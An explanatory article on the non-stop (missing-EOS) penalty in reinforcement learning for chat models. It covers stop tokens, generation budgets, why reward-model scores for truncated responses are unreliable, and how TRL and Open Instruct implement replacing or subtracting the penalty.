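# Non-stop penalties and stop-token handling in reinforcement learning for chat models

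## How a chat model stops writing, and how reinforcement learning scores the result

A non-stop penalty is a fixed negative reward for a response that contains no stop token, the special symbol a chat model uses to end an answer. Trainers use it during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The penalty is also called the "EOS trick" or "missing-EOS penalty", where EOS stands for end of sequence. It exists because training software limits the length of each answer, and some answers reach that limit before the stop token appears.

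### Tokens and the stop token

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The more recent Llama 3 has 128,000, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

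Given a prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, the model computes a number z for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

p(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u / τ)

Here v is one token, the sum runs over all tokens u, and τ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high temperature spreads it out. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

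The stop token is an ordinary entry in the vocabulary, so it has a probability at every step, including the first. A response ends when the model randomly draws this token. In the formal account in *Large Language Models* (2026), padding tokens then fill the rest of the sequence. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove that this single draw is equivalent to two draws in a row. The first determines whether the response stops or continues, and if it continues, the second determines the next token.

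Say a user asks for the capital of Australia and a model answers, "The capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney." If every word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the text has ten tokens, and the stop token is the eleventh. The stop token's probability should be close to zero after "The capital of". It might be a few percent after "Canberra", since some people would stop there, and it should be close to one after the final full stop.

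Response length is therefore random, and nothing in the sampling procedure guarantees that it stays small. If the stop token had a constant probability of 1 percent at each step, responses would average 100 tokens, but almost 2 percent would run past 400. Real stop probabilities rise and fall with the text, and a model stuck repeating itself may give the stop token almost no probability. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) defines the extreme case, an infinite sequence in which the end symbol never appears, as "non-terminating".

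### Why trainers set a generation budget

The generation budget is the maximum number of tokens a response may have during training. One reason to have one is memory. While a response grows, the software keeps intermediate results for every earlier token (the KV cache), so that it need not recompute them at each step. Their size is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × response length

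and so grows in proportion to length. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) works this out for Llama-3-70B, a model with 80 layers, eight key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number each token costs 327,680 bytes, and a sequence of 128,000 tokens costs 42 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an 80-gigabyte accelerator. Reinforcement learning needs many responses at once, and *How to Compress KV Cache in RL Post-Training?* (2026) identifies this memory as what limits the number of long responses that fit in a batch.

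The other reason is time, because the model generates tokens one after another, whereas the later update can process all the tokens of a response in parallel. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that generation takes 64 to 82 percent of the time in each training iteration, and that this share grows with the maximum response length.

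Most of that time goes to a few very long responses. In the simplest kind of training, the update waits until every response in the batch is complete, so processors that finish early sit idle. In *TAILROLL*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured a workload in which the median response had 77 tokens and the 99th percentile had 2,664. In all of their workloads, the longest response set the minimum duration of the generation phase. The traces in *BatchGen* (2026) are even more skewed, with the last eight or fewer of 256 responses, each longer than 40,000 tokens, taking up 30 to 80 percent of generation time.

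A token limit cuts this tail off. When Gholipour and colleagues trained on competition mathematics with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the 99th percentile of response length was exactly 8,192, and it would have been higher without the limit.

A token budget cuts off some responses before they finish. *PAEC* (2026) used a budget of 3,072 tokens because of computational constraints, and about a tenth of the responses reached it at the beginning of training. Larger budgets mostly postpone the problem, since responses may grow during training. In the coding stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a chat model, 11 to 28 percent of the responses in each round reached the limit even with a budget of 64,000 tokens. Doubling the budget brought the share below 0.1 percent, but not every project has enough compute to do that.

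### Ended or cut off

Generation halts when the model produces the stop token or reaches the length limit, whichever comes first. Cheng and colleagues write N for the step at which the stop token appears and T_max for the limit, so generation lasts min(N, T_max) steps. A response ended with the stop token if N ≤ T_max and was truncated otherwise. The truncation rate is the share of sampled responses that are truncated.

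Under a budget of 12 tokens, the Canberra answer ends: the stop token arrives at step 11, with one step to spare. Under a budget of 8 tokens the trainer is left with

"The capital of Australia is Canberra, not"

and no stop token. The model's probabilities were the same in both cases up to the eighth token. Only the setting in the training software differed.

With a budget of exactly 10 tokens, the text would be complete, including its full stop, but the response would still count as truncated because generation would end before the model could sample the stop token. Software can distinguish finished responses from truncated ones by checking for that token, without judging the prose.

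Yang and colleagues contrast language models with older applications of reinforcement learning, where the environment normally ends an episode, such as when the player reaches the goal, loses, or uses up a fixed number of moves. A language model's own probabilities determine the length of its response, so training can change when it stops. The exception is truncation, where an outside limit ends the response.

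### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a training loop that repeats over many batches. The trainer takes prompts from a dataset, the policy generates a response to each, a scoring procedure assigns each response a reward, and an optimiser slightly adjusts the policy's weights.

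Between the reward and the change of weights stands the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a response did than expected. A reward of 0.7 means little until one knows whether the policy usually earns 0.2 or 0.9 on that prompt. For each token in a response, the update follows

change in weights ∝ advantage × gradient of log p(token | preceding text)

The gradient is the direction in which moving the weights makes that token more likely. The weights move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

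The update treats the stop token like any other token. If the eleven-token Canberra answer has a positive advantage, the update raises the probability of stopping after "not Sydney." The eight-token fragment contains no stop token, so a positive advantage would reinforce only its eight tokens.

Trainers almost always count a reward at the end of a response in full, however many tokens came before it. Discounting the reward, so that it loses value the longer it takes to arrive, would add a reason to finish early that the standard set-up lacks. Yang and colleagues point out this implicit preference for short responses, and note that hardly anyone working on language models has tried discounting.

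### Where the reward comes from

For open-ended chat, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four continuations of a text, and trained the reward model to score that one higher than the other three. More recent reward models mostly learn from pairs of responses, one preferred and one not. The score has no natural unit. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the original language model.

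Their experiments on writing style also avoided the problem of stopping, because every continuation was exactly 24 tokens long. A chat model's answers have no fixed length.

Trainers don't need a reward model when a program can check the answer. They can instead use a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic test, such as comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or running unit tests on code. The reward is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

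A policy that chases a reward model's score without restraint drifts into strange text. The usual remedy is a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions). It charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The total reward in Ziegler and colleagues' formulation is

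R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π(y | x) the probability of the response under the current policy, ρ(y | x) its probability under the reference model, and β the strength of the penalty. With a score of 1.5, a log-ratio of 4 and β = 0.05, the total is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Since the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token, and trainers can charge it token by token.

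Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty partly to keep the policy near the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are valid. The penalty has become less common in training on verifiable rewards, and Lambert notes that many such projects have switched it off.

### PPO, GRPO and the advantage

Two algorithms recur throughout the literature on truncated responses, and they differ mainly in how they estimate what reward to expect.

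PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an additional network, called the critic or value model, to predict at every token the reward that the partial response will finally receive. In its simplest form, the advantage at a token is the reward that actually followed minus that prediction, so different tokens in one response can have different advantages. PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set proportion, often 20 percent, that token stops contributing to the update. Up to four large networks have to be in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model.

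PPO needs a reward for each token, but the reward model supplies only one number per response. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, part of a course built on the textbook, assigns every token its share of the KL penalty and adds the reward model's score at the final token. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe the same arrangement but say the score belongs to the stop token. The two descriptions agree for an answer that ended, because its final token is the stop token. They differ for a truncated answer, which has no stop token, though its final token could carry a score.

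GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Lambert traces to a paper called *DeepSeekMath*, needs no critic. The policy produces a group of responses to the same prompt, and the other members of the group show what reward to expect. For response i in a group of G,

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response receives this same advantage. Suppose four responses earn verifiable rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four earned the same reward, all four advantages would be zero and the rewards would give the policy nothing to learn from on that prompt.

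Any reward the trainer assigns to a truncated response goes through one of these calculations and changes the policy's weights. Under GRPO, it also changes the group's mean and standard deviation, and therefore the advantages of the finished responses. According to *Budget Internalization* (2026), standard GRPO gives a truncated response a reward of zero. One of the three failures in the example could therefore be a sound derivation that needed another fifty tokens, and it would get the same advantage of −0.58 as a finished wrong answer.

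The eight-token fragment about Canberra already contains the right city. A program that searches the text for "Canberra" would give it full marks, but one that looks for a final answer in a marked place would give it none. A reward model would also return a score, though Lambert warns that scores for truncated answers are unpredictable. The trainer has to choose what reward to give a response when the budget runs out before the model stops, or leave that response out of the update.

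## Why a reward model's score cannot be trusted on an unfinished response

Lambert's warning about the scores of truncated responses follows from how engineers train reward models. Training normally corrects the reward model's score only at the end of a finished response, which a truncated response doesn't have.

### One value per token

A reward model is usually a modified language model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes adding a small layer, the reward head, to a model that has already learned to write responses. The reward head produces a single number instead of next-token probabilities.

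The reward head produces one value per token. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a study of OpenAI's 2019 code, gives the example of a text that begins "he was quiet for a minute, his eyes unreadable". The value at "eyes" depends only on the words up to and including "eyes". In OpenAI's style experiments, a 64-token prompt and a 24-token response produced 88 values, and the code kept only the last one.

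Pairs of responses then train the model through a formula called the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response that labelers preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and r is the value at a response's final token. If the preferred response has a value of 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the loss is about 0.31. If the values are swapped, it is about 1.31. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which raises the preferred response's value relative to the rejected one's.

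The loss formula doesn't include the values at earlier tokens. Training changes them too, because the same weights produce every value, but a strange value in the middle of a response never increases the loss. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model that minimises the loss on full responses may give a partial response any value. In its example, a model that gives every partial response zero and every full response its proper score has the same loss as a model whose values follow the quality of the text. The theorem only establishes what the loss permits, so we need measurements to find out how real reward models score partial responses.

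### Finding the stop token

Huang and colleagues reproduced an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and published their code. The code finds the first padding token after a finished response and reads the reward model's score one position earlier, at the stop token.

With a budget of 12 tokens, the padding after the answer about Canberra starts at position 12, so the code reads the value at the stop token, position 11. With a budget of 8, the response fills all the available space, so the code finds no padding and instead returns the value at the last token, "not". No one can tell from the number alone that it came from a position the loss never trained.

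Implementations differ in where they read the reward. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's summarisation code reads it at the token just before the stop token. Huang and colleagues also mention a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI's newer systems read it at a special token reserved for that purpose. Any of these positions can work if training and scoring use the same one.

Appending a stop token to the truncated text and reading the score there does not solve the problem if the preference data contains no answers that end mid-sentence. The loss trained the reward model to score text at this kind of position, but the model would have had no examples from which to learn how to score such an ending.

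### The values in one summary

Huang and colleagues print the values for one summary. A policy with 1 billion parameters wrote it after reinforcement learning, and a reward model of the same size scored it. The summary begins "Been with GF for" and ends "leave me alone?"

| Token | Value |
|---|---|
| "Be" | −4.87 |
| "en" | −4.47 |
| "with" | −5.85 |
| "GF" | −4.99 |
| "for" | −7.04 |
| a number | −6.57 |
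| (tokens omitted in the original) | … |
| "leave" | −4.63 |
| "me" | −3.93 |
| "alone" | −1.83 |
| "?" | 0.24 |
| stop token | 0.65 |

This summary scores 0.65. If the budget had cut it off after "for", the fallback would have returned −7.04. A cut after "me" would have given −3.93, and a cut after the question mark 0.24, close to the full summary's score. These fragments are all beginnings of the same text, so most of the variation comes from where the limit happened to fall. The score drops by two points between "GF" and "for", although the word "for" provides almost no information about the summary's quality.

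Huang and colleagues found that values at tokens other than the stop token were almost always negative, for every policy and reward model they examined. They had shifted each reward model's output so that summaries written by people scored zero on average. That shift gives zero a meaning for finished summaries, but the loss doesn't determine how far from zero the other values lie. The values may rise over the last few tokens because a text about to end already looks much like a finished one, though Huang and colleagues don't test this.

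### When a penalty of −1 raises the score

Huang and colleagues replace the reward model's score with −1 when a response has no stop token. In the example, a cut after "for" would therefore raise the score by about six points.

Their other samples fit the same pattern. The pretrained models, which had not yet learned to write summaries, reached the length limit without producing a stop token, and a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters scored their outputs between roughly −5 and −9. But much of this text was also bad. One sample, which scores −5.73, repeats "I'm not sure if I should try to fix it or cut ties" until it reaches the limit. Such text may partly deserve its low score, so these samples can't isolate the effect of the missing stop token.

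A fairer comparison comes from a post by a 22-year-old who has a girlfriend and has developed feelings for a friend. One model wrote a passable summary, started the same summary again, and hit the length limit in the middle of a sentence. The reward model gave this response −2.97. Three finished summaries of the same post, from models trained only to imitate human summaries, scored lower, at −3.23, −3.42 and −3.63. The summary written by a person scored −1.66. If the truncated response had been given a fixed score of −1 instead, it would have outscored the human summary too.

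This evidence comes from a single post, but it is relevant to the penalty's purpose. Huang and colleagues give two reasons for using the penalty. The fixed score guarantees a defined reward, which they consider important because the loss trains only the value at the stop token. It also encourages the policy to finish within the budget. They call the reward "undefined" when there is no stop token. The software still returns a number, but the training objective never determined what that number should be.

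Giving unfinished responses a fixed score of −1 discourages overlong responses only if finished ones score higher than −1. After reinforcement learning, the finished summaries in the samples scored between about 1.3 and 5.5, so −1 was clearly a penalty. The finished summaries of the 22-year-old's post scored below −1, so the same score would have rewarded the model for not finishing. In both cases, the fixed score still makes the reward well defined, because it doesn't depend on where the text was cut off.

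The same argument appears in recent work on software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. *RUBAS* (2026) scores an agent's work against a written list of criteria and gives −0.5 to any run that reaches the token limit before its stop condition, on the grounds that an incomplete run can't be scored reliably. A finished run whose final response contains no reasoning loses 0.6 points, so it would score below an unfinished run if it earned less than 0.1 from the criteria.

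### Accuracy halfway through a response

In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested how accurate the untrained values are. Nikulkov trained standard reward models from seven language models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 90 percent of a public set of preference pairs. On the remaining pairs, Nikulkov measured how often the preferred response received the higher value at the final token and at the middle token, where the value depends only on the first half of the response. Guessing would give 50 percent.

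The seven reward models were right 84 to 94 percent of the time at the final token but only 48 to 60 percent at the middle token, where five of them were within about two points of guessing. This may be because the first half of a response doesn't contain enough information to judge it. To rule this out, Nikulkov trained the same language models on the same pairs with two extra loss terms. One penalises the difference between the value at each token and the final score, and the other penalises jumps in value between neighbouring tokens.

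| Starting model | Standard, final token | Standard, middle token | Modified, middle token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

Accuracy at the final token barely changed. This suggests that the first half of a response usually contains enough information for the larger models to tell which of the two is better, but standard training doesn't teach them to use it. The test cut ordinary finished responses in half, whereas a policy that reaches its token limit may be rambling or repeating itself, so accuracy on real truncated responses could differ. Still, the results show that a reward model's accuracy on finished text is a poor predictor of its accuracy on fragments.

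The additional terms push the value at each token towards a forecast of the final score:

r(x, y_1…k) = E[ r(x, y) | x, y_1…k ]

The value after k tokens should be the average final score over all the ways the response might continue. Even a good forecast is uncertain until the response ends. For example, a model asked for the capital of Italy may answer "Rome", which is correct if it stops there. If it continues with ", GA", it has named a city in the American state of Georgia, and the modified reward model lowers its score. Nikulkov found that the value often jumps at the stop token even in models with the modified training, because it isn't certain until then that nothing else will follow.

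For a truncated response, a forecast of this kind would be better than noise, but it would estimate the score of a finished response that the policy never produced. Training on it would reward a promising start regardless of how close the policy was to finishing.

The untrained values also enter PPO through the critic. Huang and colleagues start the critic as a copy of the reward model, so at first it has the same negative values at most tokens. Nikulkov found that a critic started from a standard reward model needed 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate. The critic improves because PPO keeps training it on the rewards that responses receive. The reward model's weights normally stay fixed during reinforcement learning, so its own values at those tokens don't improve.

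### Reward models that may score fragments too high

The negative values in the summarisation experiments are specific to those reward models. Other reward models can err in the opposite direction, depending on their training data and loss.

Preference data may contain truncated text. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) deliberately cut the responses in three preference datasets to between 50 and 25 percent of their length and trained reward models on what remained. Cutting to 50 or 40 percent made almost no difference on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and on some measures the models trained on shortened text did better. Cutting further reduced performance slightly. In such data both the preferred and the rejected responses break off, so the loss does not train the reward model to score truncated text lower, and an engineer who looked only at the test results would not notice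 the difference.

The same thing could happen by accident. Software for training reward models has its own length limit, which was 1,024 tokens in Nikulkov's experiments. If a program truncates long responses instead of dropping them, the final token used in the loss is sometimes an ordinary word.

Some engineers train reward models on partial responses because they need to score them. In reward-guided generation, for example, a reward model helps choose each token, so it has to score unfinished text. The reward model in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) learns to give the beginning of a text, at any length, the same score as the whole, so the first half of an excellent text should score about as high as the full text. Rashid and colleagues instead apply the Bradley–Terry loss at every length, assuming that if one response is better than another, its first i tokens are also better than the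 other's. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two partial responses' scores determines the probability that the first grows into the preferred answer.

The assumption is less reliable with real data. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) argues that a preference dataset usually contains only one or a few continuations of any given opening, so a good opening that happened to lead to a bad answer would count as bad.

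Process reward models, which are common in mathematics, also score partial work by design. Their training data marks the end of each step in a solution, and the models return a value at each mark. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats this value as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far. A truncated derivation without errors could therefore score very well. The score would be an accurate forecast, but the user would never receive an answer.

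A reward model that scores longer answers higher will also tend to score truncated responses higher, because they are as long as the length limit allows.

There is little direct evidence on how reward models' scores change when text is missing. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removed parts of the input to reward models and measured the change in score. Removing the question generally changed the score less than removing parts of the solution, which suggests that these models depend heavily on whether the solution is coherent and complete. But the measure was the absolute difference |r − r*| between the original and new scores, so it doesn't show whether scores rose or fell.

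General-purpose language models that grade answers against written criteria have no reward head, but they can also miss truncation. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five such judges score feedback for dental hygiene students. They list truncated responses among the problems that were not visible in the raw scores. One of the two models they compared appeared better partly because the other had truncated responses. They call their findings preliminary because no dental hygiene expert had graded the feedback.

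A trainer can't assume that a given reward model scores unfinished responses low. They can test this by cutting finished responses short at several points and comparing the scores of the shortened versions with those of the originals.

### Why automatic checks are different

Verifiable rewards largely avoid this problem. If the length limit cuts off a response anywhere before its final answer, the checking program finds no answer in the marked place and fails the response. The program also does not use a reward model, so it cannot mistakenly read a score at a token where the model was not trained to give one.

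*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of a mathematical reasoning model, notes that a truncated response typically receives an accuracy reward of 0 even if the policy would have reached the right answer with more tokens. In one experiment with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, some 40 percent of responses were truncated at the start of training, so there may have been many such false failures. However, these errors all make the reward too low, and the trainer knows which responses might be affected. A reward model's score for a fragment, by contrast, may be too high or too low, and the trainer cannot tell which from the score.

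## How the non-stop penalty is applied, step by step

A trainer who doesn't trust the reward model's score for a truncated response can replace it with a number chosen in advance. This adds a few lines to an ordinary training loop. The procedure below follows Huang and colleagues' description, with a variant from current software on the second-to-last line.

```
for each prompt x in the batch:
    y = sample tokens from the policy, up to the generation budget
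    if y contains a stop token: delete everything after the first one
    fill the empty places with padding tokens
    score = reward model's value at the last token before the padding
    if y contains no stop token:
        score = -1                 (replace)
        or: score = score - 1      (subtract)
    add score to the reward at the last token before the padding
```

In the procedure that Huang and colleagues reconstruct from OpenAI's summarisation project, the first two steps are to sample the full number of tokens, even if a stop token appears early, and then delete everything after the stop token. Sampling a fixed number of tokens gives every response in a batch the same length, which keeps the code simple. This wastes little computation with a budget of 53 tokens, but the waste would be enormous with a budget of 64,000, so generation then has to end at the stop token.

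Suppose the budget is 12 tokens and the policy answers the question about Australia's capital twice. The first answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney." with its stop token at position 11, followed by one stray token. The second is "The capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, although many", which fills all 12 positions. The reward model gives the first answer 1.5 and the second 3.

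| Step | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sample 12 tokens | Stop token at position 11 | No stop token |
| Cut and pad | Padding replaces the stray token | No change |
| Score | 1.5 | 3 |
| Test for a stop token | Found | Not found |
| Final score if −1 replaces the old one | 1.5 | −1 |
| Final score after subtracting 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Without a penalty, the unfinished answer has the higher score. Replacing its score puts it below the finished answer, but subtracting 1 does not.

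The non-stop penalty replaces only the reward model's score. The KL penalty still applies to every token, so a truncated response whose score is replaced with −1, with a total log-ratio of 4 and β = 0.05, has a total reward of −1 − 0.05 × 4 = −1.2.

### From full stops to stop tokens

The penalty began with Ziegler and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books. Many of the 24-token continuations would have ended mid-sentence. To make the labelers' comparisons more natural, they showed labelers only continuations with a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and cut the text at that full stop. During reinforcement learning, they gave any continuation without a full stop in that range a fixed reward of −1.

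They describe the full stop as "a crude approximation" for the end of a sentence, since the one in "Mr." would also satisfy the rule. They chose it because it was easy to build into the training loop and good enough to make the labelers' work somewhat easier. The rule probably also helped in a way they don't mention. Their reward model learned from text that ended at a full stop, and the penalty discouraged the policy from producing text that didn't.

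For summaries, the policy could write up to 75 tokens, and the rule required a line break between tokens 55 and 75. A summary whose only line break came at token 30 would also have received −1, so this version penalised summaries for ending too early as well as too late. A penalty based on the stop token sets no minimum length, so even a one-word answer avoids it if the policy ends the answer with that token.

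OpenAI's next summarisation project, by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020, used a real stop token and may also have used a penalty. Huang and colleagues noticed that the summaries from OpenAI's released model always ended with a stop token and stayed below 48 tokens, the maximum length of the human-written summaries in the training data. They point to the lines of OpenAI's code that sample a fixed number of tokens and cut the text at the stop token, but they only "suspect" that Stiennon and colleagues penalised summaries by replacing their score with −1, as Ziegler and colleagues had done.

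The released model's behaviour fits that guess but doesn't prove it. Before reinforcement learning, the policy had learned to imitate human summaries of at most 48 tokens, which could have taught it to stop in time without any penalty.

Huang and colleagues did replace the score with −1 in their own reproduction. They set the budget at 53 tokens instead of 48 because their model's tokenizer splits the same human summaries into slightly more tokens.

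### What −1 and −10 mean on their own scales

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later used a larger penalty. The paper compared PPO with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its PPO runs had a budget of 1,024 tokens, and the reward for truncated responses was set to "a large negative number", with −10 as the example. The paper also compared its code with five other open-source projects (Quark, Rainier, Crystal, FG-RLHF and AlpacaFarm), none of which applied a non-stop penalty. Many published PPO results from that period therefore come from training without one.

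The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where several of these researchers worked, used −10 again for Tülu 3, a family of open chat models released in November 2024. The value was the same whether a reward model or a program scored the answers. The program gave 10 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

These penalties can't be compared without knowing what other responses earned.

| Training | Reward for an unfinished response | Scale of the other rewards |
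|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | −1 | The original model's text has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | −1 | Human-written summaries average 0 |
| Ivison and colleagues | −10, for example | No rescaling, so the range depends on the reward model |
| Tülu 3 with automatic checks | −10 | 10 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one |

In Ziegler and colleagues' work, a score of −1 was one standard deviation below the average for the original model's text. If those scores followed a bell curve, about 16 percent of the original model's continuations would have scored lower. In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, scores on the validation data had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.9, depending on the size of the reward model. A score of −1 there was therefore about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation below the average human summary.

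In Tülu 3, a correct answer earned 10, a finished wrong answer 0, and an unfinished response −10. The −10 corresponds to a penalty of −1 in a system where a correct answer earns 1. The training code also rescaled the advantages, which removes most of the effect of using larger rewards. The main exception is the KL penalty, which matters only a tenth as much with the same β when the other rewards are ten times larger.

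Ivison and colleagues did not rescale their reward models' scores, and they note that the range can differ greatly between reward models. Without rescaling, a trainer who replaces an unfinished response's score needs a number below almost any score the reward model might give a finished response. This may be why they chose −10, though they don't explain the choice. The Tülu 3 team chose a reward of 10 for a correct answer after pilot experiments and did not tune it further.

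### Replacing the score or subtracting from it

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, has used both versions of the penalty. The release notes reproduced in *pypi trl 0.9.3* announce an experimental trainer called PPOv2, designed to follow OpenAI's PPO code more closely. The *PPOv2 Trainer* documentation describes three relevant settings: one cuts responses at the stop token, another switches the penalty on, and the third sets the value that replaces the score of an unfinished response.

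The current documentation, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, describes a single penalty setting called `missing_eos_penalty`. The software subtracts this number from the reward model's score and no longer replaces the score. The two versions can have opposite effects:

| Reward model's score for a truncated response | Replaced by −1 | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
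| −7 | −1 | −8 |

Replacing the score with the penalty can raise a very low score, as it would have for the Reddit post summary that was cut off after "for". Subtracting the penalty instead always lowers the score, whatever scale the reward model uses.

Subtracting a penalty, unlike replacing the score with a fixed value, keeps all the arbitrary variation in the reward model's scores for truncated text. Suppose the reward model scores two truncated responses −7 and −4. A penalty of 1 lowers them to −8 and −5, so the policy still receives a three-point difference that may not reflect any difference in quality.

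Subtraction also gives a weaker guarantee that finished responses score higher than truncated ones. A replacement score only has to be lower than the worst finished score, but a subtracted constant has to exceed the most by which a truncated response could outscore a finished one. In the validation data of Huang and colleagues, the highest and lowest scores were 11 to 15 points apart, depending on the reward model. Subtracting 1 would rarely change the order of two responses that far apart. Gaps this large are extreme cases, but training tends to find responses with unusually high scores.

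Replacing the score with −10 and subtracting 10 from it give the same result when a truncated response starts with a score of 0, as it normally does under an automatic check. For the grade-school mathematics problems in Tülu 3's training, however, the checker took the last number in the response as the answer. A policy could solve a problem, keep writing, and hit the limit while the correct number was still the last one in the text. Such a response would have earned 10 before the penalty. Replacement changes that score to −10, while subtraction changes it to 0, the same score as a finished wrong answer.

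Ai2's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, a documentation page for its open-source training code, Open Instruct, shows how to set up the penalty. The option `--stop_token eos` cuts each response at the stop token, and `--penalty_reward_value -10.0` sets the penalty. Ai2 writes that it penalises the model "by -10.0", which could mean that -10.0 is added to the reward or replaces it. Replacement is more likely, because TRL's older trainer used an option with the same name for the replacement value.

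Anyone moving between the two libraries also has to change the penalty's sign. Open Instruct takes a negative number because the setting is a reward. TRL's current setting is an amount to subtract, and Hugging Face specifies that it must be positive. Setting it to −10 in TRL would add ten points to every truncated response and train the policy not to finish.

TRL applies no penalty unless the user sets `missing_eos_penalty`, which Hugging Face recommends doing. The setting that cuts responses at the stop token is also off by default. The default response limit is 53 tokens, the same as in the summarisation experiments, which is enough for a one-sentence summary but not for most chat answers. A user who switches on the penalty without raising this limit would penalise almost any answer longer than a short paragraph.

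Hugging Face says the penalty can help a model produce more coherent responses, but its published results provide little evidence about which version does this better. In both sets of documentation, a 1-billion-parameter model started from the same imitation-trained policy and reward model, and trained on a million responses with the same learning rate. A language model then judged the trained model's summaries.

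| Documentation | Penalty | Judge | Preferred before PPO | Preferred after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOv2 Trainer | Replaces the score | GPT-3.5 | 34.4% | 52.8% |
| PPO Trainer | Subtracts 1 | GPT-4o mini | 33.0% | 64.7% |

The run with subtraction did better, but it used a different judge, and other parts of the code may also have changed. The starting policy had also learned from short human summaries, so few of its responses may have reached the limit. A fair test would change only the penalty and report how many responses it affected.

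Both libraries log the number of stop tokens in the responses, which a trainer can use to calculate the truncation rate and see whether the penalty has any effect. If each response contains at most one stop token, a batch of 512 responses with 460 stop tokens has 52 truncated responses, a truncation rate of about 10 percent.

### How the penalty reaches the tokens in PPO

Ivison and colleagues add the response's reward at its last token, as is usual in PPO. If a response is truncated at their limit of 1,024 tokens, they therefore apply the −10 penalty at token 1,024, which is usually an ordinary word or part of one.

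The penalty then spreads backwards through a calculation called generalised advantage estimation. At each token, the software computes a surprise δ, which is the reward at that token plus the change in the critic's prediction. It then adds up the surprises from that token onwards, giving less weight to those further away:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

Ivison et al. and Huang et al. both set λ to 0.95. Suppose the critic predicts a final reward of 2 throughout a response, which is then truncated and receives −10. Ignoring the KL penalty, the surprise is −12 at the last token and zero at every other token.

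| Distance from the last token | Advantage |
|---|---|
| 0 tokens | −12 |
| 20 tokens | −4.3 |
| 100 tokens | −0.07 |

At first, the penalty mainly makes the last few dozen tokens less likely. These may be good words that happened to be near the limit, while the digression that used up the token budget may have started 500 tokens earlier and is almost unaffected.

Credit assignment improves as the critic learns. If the critic has been trained on many digressions that ended in a penalty, its predicted value falls when a new one begins, which gives the tokens where the digression started a negative advantage. The effectiveness of a non-stop penalty in PPO therefore depends on how well the critic can predict that a response will reach the length limit.

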